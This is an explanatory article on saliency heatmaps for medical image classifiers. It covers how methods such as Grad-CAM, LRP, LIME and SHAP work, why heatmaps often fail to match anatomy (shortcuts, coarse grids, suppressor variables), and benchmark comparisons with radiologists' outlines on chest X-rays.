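# Linking saliency heatmaps to anatomy and disease in medical images

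## What does a saliency heatmap of a medical image show?

A saliency heatmap is an image-sized grid of scores, each recording how much one pixel or patch of an image influenced one output of a model. The score of a pixel, patch or region is called its relevance. Developers of medical image classifiers usually overlay the heatmap on the scan in transparent colour, with red for the highest relevance. A classifier for X-rays, retinal scans, brain MRI or tissue slides returns its diagnosis as a number, which gives a doctor nothing to check. The heatmap shows the doctor where to look, but not which organ the pixels belong to, which disease sign they show, or what about them mattered to the model. Linking heatmaps to anatomy and disease means adding this information and then testing whether it is true of the model.

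A well-known early example is *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), in which a Stanford team trained a neural network to estimate the probability of pneumonia from a frontal chest X-ray and printed a heatmap beside the result. One of the study's radiologists wrote the captions for the example images, crediting the model with detecting disease in the left lower and right upper lobes of one patient and with focusing on the right lower chest of another, who had a large pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). Doctors want these links to anatomy and disease, but the network produced only a probability and a grid of numbers, and the radiologist identified the lobes and lesions by eye.

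Nothing in the training of this network involved a place. Rajpurkar and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, in which software had extracted up to 14 disease labels per image from the written radiology reports. These are image-level labels: each one means that a disease is present somewhere in the image. The researchers shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels and adjusted the network to reduce the loss

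L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the image carries the pneumonia label and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability that the network assigns to pneumonia. The weight w₊ is the share of negative images in the training set and w₋ the share of positive ones, so the rarer pneumonia images count for more. No term refers to position. A network that arrives at the right p from the wrong part of the image pays no penalty for it.

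The last operation in such a network converts a raw number, called the class score, into a probability. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 to about 0.88. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave a second version of the network 14 outputs, one per disease, so a single X-ray has 14 class scores and can have 14 different heatmaps.

### Methods for computing a heatmap

Gradient methods measure how the class score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, in which the size of each pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, with weights equal to the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Their heatmap shows the absolute value of each pixel's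 derivative, and a single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. Because the absolute value discards the sign, the map does not distinguish pixels that support a class from pixels that contradict it, as Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*. The derivative also does not measure how much of the present score each pixel supplied.

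Grad-CAM works further inside the network. The late layers of a convolutional network hold feature maps, small grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, add these grids together, weighting each by its effect on the class score y:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, Z is the number of cells in it, and αₖ is the average derivative of the class score over those cells. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. (The original CheXNet heatmaps come from class activation mapping, an older relative that takes the weights directly from the network's last layer and so fits only certain architectures.)

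Suppose two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid are [4, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 2, 2], with the top row before the semicolon, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is [2, 0; −0.5, −0.5], and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the heatmap is [2, 0; 0, 0]. The pattern in the bottom row lowered the class score, but a viewer cannot tell those cells from the top-right one, where neither pattern appeared. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because those places probably belong to other categories in the image, and they found that the maps located objects less well when the negative values were kept.

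The grid is coarse. A network that takes in 224 by 224 pixels often ends in feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image. If the X-ray spans 35 centimetres of the patient, each cell spans 5 centimetres. The smooth blobs on the screen are interpolated from 49 numbers, which is one of several reasons heatmaps do not follow the outlines of organs and lesions.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the pixels of an image. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) pass the score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total the same at every layer, until each pixel has a share. Their basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has relevance 3 and its two inputs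 contributed 4 and −1, they receive 4 and −1, which add up to 3. LRP therefore preserves the signs of the contributions, unlike Grad-CAM. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to microscope images of tissue, with red for pixels in favour of a class and blue for pixels against it. Keeping the total the same does not guarantee a meaningful heatmap, though. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign as the output, which makes no sense for most images.

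Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The method is easy to understand but slow, because the network must process the image again for each position of the square. A 32-pixel square that moves in steps of 8 pixels has 625 positions on a 224-pixel image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the sliding square with many random masks and defined a pixel's importance as the average score over the masks that leave it visible.

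LIME and SHAP also hide parts of the image, but work with regions and fit a simple model to the results. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of them, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original image. Each superpixel's coefficient is its relevance.

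SHAP takes its rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give each region its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the regions to the image. Say the class score is 1 with two regions hidden, 3 with only region A visible, 2 with only region B visible, and 6 with both visible. A contributes 2 if added first and 4 if added after B, so its value is the average, 3. B contributes 1 if added first and 3 if added after A, so its value is 2. The two values add up to 5, the full rise from 1 to 6. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of such contributions, only this averaging satisfies three reasonable conditions, and that LIME with its usual settings does not satisfy them all. The proof covers only how to divide the score, so the user must still choose what counts as a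 region and what a "hidden" region should look like.

### Structure, finding and property

A clinician who sees a hot area on a scan will want to know which structure it lies on, which finding (a disease sign that a radiologist would name) it shows, and which property of the area raised the score. None of the methods above provides any of this by itself, because each only assigns numbers to coordinates or patches.

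Doctors can often name the structure under a highlighted patch at a glance, but some images make this difficult. On a chest X-ray, ribs, lung, heart and spine overlap, so one pixel can belong to several of them. In other images, the relevant structures are thinner than the patch. Optical coherence tomography scans, for example, show the retina as a stack of fine layers, and disease typically keeps to particular ones. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *SAIL* that standard heatmaps of these scans are often diffuse and ignore the layers. A patch that spreads over four layers does not identify the diseased one. The sharp borders in a LIME map do not help much, because they come from similarity between neighbouring pixels. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which grew out of work on medical images, lists among LIME's main weaknesses that it divides images into superpixels without semantic understanding,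 and lets users draw the regions by hand.

A heatmap is harder to link to a finding than to anatomy. One labelled "pleural effusion" shows which pixels influenced the effusion score, and these may not be where the effusion is. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) includes an X-ray that the model correctly classified as showing both pneumonia and pleural effusion. The Grad-CAM colours for pneumonia fell accurately on the areas of concern, but those for the effusion were not where one would expect them. In one of the CheXNet examples, the patient has a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. A coarse patch over that side of the chest would be equally consistent with a network that had learned to recognise either collapsed lungs or tubes.

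Even when the structure and the finding are known, a heatmap doesn't show which property the classifier responded to. A lung mass's size, density and margin all occupy the same pixels, so if the heatmap covers the mass, the classifier may have responded to the irregular margin that makes a radiologist suspect cancer, or merely to a bright blob. For an enlarged heart, the relevant property is the heart's width relative to the chest, which no single spot contains. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit in LIME, noting that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain why a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image. Finer maps help somewhat. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM locates a cat without making clear why the network calls it a tiger cat. They made the stripes visible by multiplying in a pixel-level gradient map,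 but a person still had to recognise them as stripes.

### Localisation and faithfulness

Researchers judge heatmaps by two standards, localisation and faithfulness. Localisation is how closely a heatmap matches a region that experts have marked, and faithfulness is how closely it matches what changes the model's output. A heatmap can do well on one and badly on the other, and confusing the two causes much of the trouble in this field.

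Suppose an X-ray is divided into a two-by-two grid, and a radiologist marks the bottom row as the site of an effusion. Heatmap P assigns the relevances [1, 2; 3, 4] and heatmap Q assigns [1, 4; 2, 3]. Suppose also that the classifier relies mainly on the top-right cell, outside the marked region.

The hit rate is the proportion of images in which the hottest point falls inside the reference region. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as the "pointing game". P scores a hit because its hottest cell, with a value of 4, is in the bottom row, while Q scores a miss. Measuring overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), requires a threshold. If cells of at least 2 count as hot, each map has three hot cells, two of them in the marked row. The hot cells and the marked row together cover three cells, so the IoU is 2/3 for both maps. The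 relevance share is the fraction of the total relevance inside the region, which is 7/10 for P and 5/10 for Q. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) proposed this measure as "relevance mass accuracy". An even heatmap would also score 0.5, because the marked row fills half the image. Anatomical enrichment corrects for this by dividing the relevance share by the region's share of the area.

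The deletion and insertion tests, from Petsiuk and colleagues, measure faithfulness without using the radiologist's marks. The deletion test removes cells from hottest to coldest and records the probability after each step. Suppose that with P's order the probability runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1. Removing the two hottest cells barely changes it, but removing the third lowers it sharply. The area under this curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, is 0.6. With Q's order the probability runs 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, and the area is 0.3. A small area is good because it means that the cells ranked as important were important. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the cells in the same order, so a large area is good. In this example, P gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and an area of 0.4, while Q gives 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and an area of 0.7.

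| Measure | Heatmap P | Heatmap Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest cell in the marked region | hit | miss |
| Overlap (IoU) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Relevance share | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.70 |

P agrees better with the radiologist and Q with the classifier. A doctor who saw only P would come away reassured, wrongly.

Each of these measures has weaknesses. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) uses two chest X-rays to show that hit rate and overlap (IoU) can disagree on the same image. A heatmap for pleural effusion had an IoU of only 0.078 with the radiologists' outline but counted as a hit, while an annotation of an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, including the heart) reached 0.682 but counted as a miss. Arras and colleagues add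 that IoU favours maps that fill the whole region, although a classifier may need only part of it. They also note that pointing at the centre of the image earns a good hit rate on ordinary photographs. A more basic objection applies to all the localisation measures. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that if a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a correct heatmap should highlight the road, but it will score poorly when compared with a box around the car.

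The deletion and insertion tests avoid that problem but introduce another. An image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may be an artefact of the holes. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network might mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain background for a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion, they fill the removed pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct small blurred areas from their surroundings. Even a constant value is not neutral on an X-ray, because air also appears black. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps while insertion favours spread-out ones, and deletion is more trustworthy because its first steps stay close to the original image.

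In real medical images, as on the grid of four cells, localisation can improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a brain tumour classifier on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One version had an extra training term that rewarded it when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image matched the flipped or cropped map of the original. With that term, the hit rate rose from 27% to 36% and the share of relevance inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. The insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion area worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a further removal test gave 0.57 for both versions. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between the five splits of the data. The experiment therefore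 gives no good reason to think that the extra term made the heatmaps describe their classifier more faithfully, even though it put more of the relevance on the tumour.

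## Why do heatmaps not follow the outlines of organs and lesions?

A heatmap can miss the relevant organ altogether. *Automated assessment of cardiac pathologies on cardiac MRI* includes an example in which a network assessed the heart of a person without heart disease. The hottest areas of the Grad-CAM map lay on the chest muscles, the spleen, the intestines and the lower end of a kidney. Some causes of such mismatches lie in what the network learned and others in how the heatmap method works. A mismatch can also arise when the network has learned the best possible rule and the heatmap describes it correctly. A developer who mistakes one cause for another may replace the heatmap method when the classifier is at fault.

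### Labels without locations

A network trained on image-level labels can rely on any cue that yields the right probability, and once it has a good cue, the CheXNet loss does little to make it learn another. For an image that shows the disease, the derivative of the loss with respect to the class score is −w₊(1 − p). Its size falls from 0.5w₊ at p = 0.5 to 0.01w₊ at p = 0.99, so the training signal from such an image becomes fifty times weaker.

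In an upright patient, for example, the fluid of a pleural effusion collects at the bottom of the chest and first blunts the sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. If that corner is enough for the network to predict effusion with a probability of 0.99, further training will hardly push it to respond to the rest of the fluid. A correct heatmap would then cover the corner, while a radiologist would outline the whole effusion.

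The cue can also lie outside the diseased organ. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, after hiding different parts of the images. In the harshest version, they blacked out a rectangle containing the lungs. Networks trained and tested on these images still reached an AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.72 and 0.60. For all five diseases studied, networks trained on whole images did better when tested with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

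Some of this evidence is legitimate. An effusion lies between the lung and the chest wall, so part of it may remain visible when a mask covers only the lung. Two lung shapes on a black background are also unlike anything a network trained on whole images has processed. Still, the researchers had to widen the visible area well beyond the lung borders before the results came close to those for whole images, which suggests the networks relied on something next to the lungs.

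The same team found a different pattern in photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks scored 0.78 when only the disc was visible. Those trained and tested without the disc scored 0.58, or 0.44 when the researchers removed a whole box around it. Both experiments used the same network architecture, so the difference probably comes from the images. But the retinal collection had only 1,345 images, which may be too few for a network to learn faint cues from outside the disc.

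*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a more direct test for individual findings. The researchers hid the area inside the box that radiologists had drawn around a finding and counted how many correct answers changed. In an image-only comparison model, 6% changed. In three vision-language models, which take an image and a text and answer in text, between 18% and 34% changed. Some findings had a second box that stayed visible, but even for findings with only one box, just 7% of the image-only model's correct answers changed. These percentages understate the influence of the marked region, because an answer can stay the same while the score behind it drops. Even so, most of the correct answers did not depend on that region alone.

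### Coarse feature maps

On a chest X-ray with Grad-CAM cells 5 centimetres wide, a round nodule 1 centimetre across fills about 3% of a cell. Even if the map highlighted only the cell containing the nodule, about 97% of its relevance would fall outside the nodule.

In video, a heatmap can blur across time as well as space. *Efficient deep learning-based automated diagnosis from echocardiography with contrastive self-supervised learning* applies Grad-CAM to a network that detects severe narrowing of the aortic valve in ultrasound clips of the heart. For a clip of 32 frames, the map has 7 by 7 cells in space and 4 in time. The researchers stretched it to 112 by 112 pixels and 32 frames, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels and eight frames. They then made a single picture by keeping each pixel's highest value across the clip. Because the heart moves and the valve opens and closes during the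 clip, the hot area in the picture may combine several positions and not match the anatomy in any one frame.

A cell's position is also only a rough guide to where the evidence is. A network computes each cell's values in a late feature map from a window of the image called the receptive field, which in a deep network can be as large as the whole image. A cell over the middle of the lung can therefore respond to something at the lung's edge, in which case Grad-CAM will colour the middle.

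Coarse heatmaps can still highlight roughly the right area. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from X-rays that *PulmoX-Net*, a lung disease classifier, had classified correctly, and found that 95 at least partly matched the expected area. The paper nevertheless describes Grad-CAM as coarse localisation and warns against reading its heatmaps as outlines of lesions. Methods that score single pixels, such as LRP, avoid the coarse grid, but they can't correct a network that has learned the wrong cue.

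### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The best-known medical case is from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a network in the same way and examined it in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while those without it came from the much larger American collection used to train CheXNet.

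Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. In a 2021 article by the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" and said it allows a system to "just learn to recognize datasets". The team also assembled a second pair of collections, both from the same region of Spain, which they expected to be less prone to the problem. Networks trained on either pair had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from that pair and between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also did not close when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

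Heatmaps helped to find the reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, the letters that show left and right on an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the markers affected the model's output. When they replaced the marker on a COVID-positive X-ray with one from a COVID-negative X-ray, the class score fell from 10.0 to 4.4, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This drop cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, but the predicted probability stayed near 99%, so the marker was a strong cue for this image but not the only one. Moving the collarbones of a negative X-ray to its top edge raised the score, which suggests that the model also used how staff had positioned the patients as a shortcut.

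Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. Networks recognised a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in one pair of collections as in the other. If COVID-19 was more common among men in both pairs, a network could improve its accuracy in both by recognising men.

According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, the problem extends beyond COVID-19, and more data doesn't necessarily help. Sourget and colleagues cite studies in which chest drains influenced the detection of a collapsed lung. Some shortcuts do contain information about the patient. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* mentions networks that predicted a bad outcome partly from the "portable" marker on a chest X-ray. The marker usually means the patient is sicker, though it doesn't show anything about the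 lungs.

On microscope slides, the misleading cue can be real tissue from the wrong organ. Fragments from one patient sometimes end up on another patient's slide during preparation. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023) cites rates of up to 3% of slides and tests three models for placenta and one for prostate biopsies. Each model splits a slide into patches and gives every patch an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Pathologists can use these weights as a heatmap of areas that deserve a closer look.

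The researchers added patches from other organs to patients' slides and left the patients' own tissue untouched. A foreign patch often received more attention than a patch of the patient's tissue. Adding high-attention bladder patches with a total area of only 0.033 square millimetres gave the prostate model a false positive rate of 97%. The bladder sample came from a low-grade tumour, so the model may have responded to features that the two cancers share, but a pathologist would have recognised the tissue as foreign and ignored it. Added blood caused one of the placenta models to misclassify normal slides as slides with blood clots.

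The bladder tissue was not strictly a shortcut, because it had not predicted the label in training. The models had never had to learn which tissue to ignore. But the result is much the same for a pathologist looking at the heatmap, because the hot area still lies on something unrelated to the patient's disease.

### Suppressor variables

Relevance can also fall on healthy tissue because the network needs it to cancel noise. Let y be 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not, and let h be scanner noise that changes the brightness of two pixels by the same amount:

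X₁ = y + h (the lesion pixel)

X₂ = h (the healthy pixel)

In one patient, y = 1 and h = 3, so the lesion pixel is 4 and the healthy pixel is 3. In another, y = 0 and h = 4, so both pixels are 4. The lesion pixel on its own cannot separate these patients because it is 4 in both. The rule X₁ − X₂ gives 1 for the first patient and 0 for the second, and it is right for every other patient too. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, so the healthy pixel counts as much as the lesion pixel. Yet the healthy pixel contains only noise, and a doctor who knew only its value would have to guess whether the patient had the disease.

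Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction without being associated with the outcome. Common heatmap methods still mark it as relevant. A map of absolute gradients assigns 1 to both pixels. For the first patient, LRP assigns 4 to the lesion pixel and −3 to the healthy one, and a viewer would read the −3 as evidence against the disease. Occlusion also marks the healthy pixel as important, because setting it to 0 changes the output from 1 to 4. All three methods describe the model correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the healthy pixel shows a sign of disease.

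*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same two-variable example and adds a medical one. A model might predict epilepsy from seizure activity in one part of the brain and use a recording from an unaffected part to remove noise. A heatmap may then highlight both parts. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model corrects for sex, but a clinician who sees that sex influenced the result may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

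Wilming and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature's influence on the model from its statistical association with the disease, and argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if it has that association. They generated images in which they knew every pixel's association, trained linear classifiers on them and compared a range of explanation methods. Most methods, including LRP, LIME and SHAP, failed to separate informative pixels from suppressors.

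In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) extend this criticism to the field as a whole. Developers usually start with an algorithm and treat its output as the definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues ask them to state first which question an explanation should answer and what would make the answer correct, and then to test the method on data with known answers. Testing for faithfulness is not enough, because a perfectly faithful map in the example above still highlights the healthy pixel. Haufe and colleagues accordingly list pixel flipping, a relative of the deletion test, among the techniques that assign importance to suppressors.

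For linear models, one remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between the pixel and the model's output. The output X₁ − X₂ equals y, so if y and h are independent, its covariance with the lesion pixel is the variance of y and its covariance with the healthy pixel is zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to non-linear models by calculating such a relationship among training images similar to the one being explained. Their method highlighted fewer irrelevant areas in synthetic tests. However, it needs representative training images, and each region must show the same thing in every image, which is hard to achieve when patients differ in size, shape and position.

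Testing each pixel separately for an association can also be too strict. In another example from the same paper, the label depends on whether two signals have the same sign. Neither signal alone predicts the label, so the criterion would class both as unimportant, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues call their definition preliminary. It is also uncertain how much relevance heatmaps give to suppressors in clinical classifiers, because nobody can list which pixels of a real scan are independent of the disease.

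### A location is not a property

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that a heatmap does not show which feature of the hot area the network used, and that clinicians tend to assume it was the one they would have used themselves. On an X-ray of pneumonia, for example, the hot area may contain cloudy lung tissue, part of the heart's border and a fine texture from the scanner. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), writes that saliency maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking".

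Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and fluid fills the space. A brain MRI can also show a change in the tissue's signal without any loss of volume. Both changes can have the same effect on a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). If healthy tissue has a brightness of 100 and fluid a brightness of 20, a voxel that shrinkage leaves a quarter full of fluid has a brightness of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. If the tissue stays in place but its signal drops by a fifth, the brightness is also 80. The network may be able to tell the two apart from the surrounding voxels, but a heatmap that highlights the hippocampus looks the same either way. The difference matters to a doctor because shrinkage means lost tissue, whereas a change in signal could come from another disease process or just from a different scanner setting.

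The property a network responds to also affects where a correct heatmap should fall. When the hippocampus shrinks, the voxels that change most lie along its border, where fluid has replaced tissue. A network that responds to volume could therefore produce a hot rim around a cool centre. For an enlarged heart, the informative pixels lie at the left and right borders of the heart and at the chest wall. An expert's outline of the whole organ includes a large interior that such a network hardly needs.

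Heatmaps therefore make it easier to see that a classifier is relying on the wrong location than on the wrong property of the right location. *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging*, a systematic review, gives skull thickness as an example of a feature an Alzheimer's classifier should not rely on. A developer who saw heat on the skull would notice the problem. If the classifier instead relied on a scanner-dependent change in the brightness of the hippocampus, the heat would fall where a doctor expects it, so the map would look reassuring.

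### Faults of the heatmap and faults of the model

A hot area outside the lesion may correctly show that the model uses other evidence, as with the road beneath the cars in the example from Petsiuk and colleagues. In the COVID-19 study, the heat on the laterality markers was accurate, and the fault was in the network, which relied on them. A better heatmap method would have highlighted the same markers, perhaps with sharper edges.

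Sometimes a heatmap extends beyond the outline of a lesion because the surrounding tissue is also relevant, not because anything is at fault. *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, a review, describes a network that predicts the course of lung cancer from CT scans. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the inside and margins of the tumour and its relation to the pleura, the lining of the lung. Clinicians consider similar features when they judge a patient's outlook. The heat on the pleura would count as an error if the maps were compared with an outline of the tumour alone.

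The heatmap is at fault when the highlighted pixels have little influence on the output. Irmakci and colleagues may have found a case of this in one of their placenta models, which estimates the length of a pregnancy. It gave umbilical cord tissue some of its highest attention weights, but adding that tissue did not cause errors. Hatherley and colleagues cite a more troubling result from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that explanation methods can produce plausible-looking results even for untrained networks. Such a map can't be evidence that a network has learned anything about a disease.

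Rudin argues that any explanation separate from the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. Hatherley and colleagues reply that scientists learn a great deal from simplified models that are literally false, and that an approximate explanation can still help users predict how an output will change. This is a fair defence of approximation in general, but it supports a particular heatmap only if someone has checked that the approximation holds in the areas it highlights.

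The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues is a good model for such a check. For the heart scan whose heatmap highlighted the spleen and kidney, a developer could replace those organs with the same region from another patient's scan, then compare the change in the score with the change after replacing equally large areas elsewhere. A clearly larger change would mean that the heatmap was right and the network depended on tissue outside the heart. The network might be using that tissue as a shortcut, or as a suppressor that helps it correct for the scanner's brightness, and the swap alone would not show which. If the score barely moved, the heatmap would more likely be wrong. Comparing the heatmap with a radiologist's outline would not help here because this patient had no heart disease and therefore no lesion to outline.

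## How closely do heatmaps match what radiologists mark?

When a patient has a lesion, a radiologist can outline it, and researchers can measure how well a heatmap matches the outline. Two groups did this on a large scale for chest X-rays in 2020 and 2021, and researchers still use the outlines one group published.

### The first benchmarks

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heatmap methods on two public collections. One had 10,675 X-rays with an outline of every pneumothorax, and the other had 14,863 X-rays with boxes around areas of pneumonia. The team trained classifiers on image-level labels alone, then checked whether the heatmaps located the disease, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed similar when the network was retrained or a different architecture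 was used. All eight methods failed at least one of these tests.

To score how well the heatmaps located disease, the team treated each pixel's relevance as a prediction that the disease is present at that pixel. Any cut-off gives a precision (the share of pixels above the cut-off that lie inside the outline) and a recall (the share of outlined pixels above the cut-off). The area under the precision-recall curve combines the results from all cut-offs, and a perfect map scores 1. For pneumothorax, the heatmaps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, with the best score from XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of the image. A U-Net, a network trained on the outlines themselves, scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the heatmaps scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained to draw boxes.

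The comparison with the U-Net may be unfair to the heatmaps, because the U-Net had learned from outlines and the classifiers had not. Arun and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with an easier baseline. They averaged all the outlines in the training and validation images into one picture and used it as the "heatmap" for every patient. This picture contains no information about the individual patient, yet it scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. Only XRAI did significantly better. Grad-CAM was statistically indistinguishable from the average outline for pneumothorax and scored below it for pneumonia.

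XRAI failed the test with random weights. The researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and measured each new map's structural similarity to the original on a scale from 0 to 1. A method passed if the two maps ended up less alike than maps of two different X-rays. Grad-CAM passed on both collections. XRAI's maps stayed too similar on both, so part of what they showed came from the X-ray itself, regardless of what the network had learned. Training still mattered somewhat, because XRAI located the disease better with trained weights than with random ones.

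The repeatability results are harder to interpret, because two classifiers can be equally accurate but rely on different evidence, in which case their heatmaps should differ. When the team trained the same architecture twice on the pneumothorax images, the two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.643 for XRAI and 0.176 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Two U-Nets reached 0.976. Arun and colleagues concede that explanations need not agree across models. It would still be awkward for a doctor if a software update moved the highlighted area without changing the diagnosis.

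Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists. They trained classifiers on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and tested them on 668 X-rays from 500 other patients. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on the test images as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, so the team could score heatmaps and humans against the same reference. The team published the outlines as CheXlocalize.

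Of the seven methods tested, Grad-CAM did best overall when applied to a DenseNet-121, the CheXNet architecture. Its average overlap (IoU) with the reference was still 24% below that of the three radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% below theirs. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hit rate. Accurate classification did not guarantee accurate heatmaps. For example, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.969 for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. Five years later, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) still found a gap in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measuring a Grad-CAM hit rate of at most 0.575 on CheXlocalize images, against 0.888 for radiologists.

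The size and shape of a finding explain much of the variation in overlap. In Saporta and colleagues' regressions, IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding, and fell by 0.43 from the most compact to the most elongated. A radiologist who reviewed the maps with the team noticed that the highlighted areas often crossed anatomical borders, and that separate lesions tended to merge into one large area. The researchers suspect this happens because the grid in their networks was coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

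For some findings, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference more than the radiologists did. Its overlap was more than twice theirs for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and it was also higher for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Findings like these have vague borders, and two experts can agree that one is present but outline it quite differently. Even for an enlarged heart, where the radiologists' overlap was highest, their IoU was only 0.72.

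### What a low overlap can prove

A heatmap that overlaps little with radiologists' marks is a poor guide to where the disease is. This is reason enough for a hospital not to use one to locate lesions, and Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to detect or outline the disease instead.

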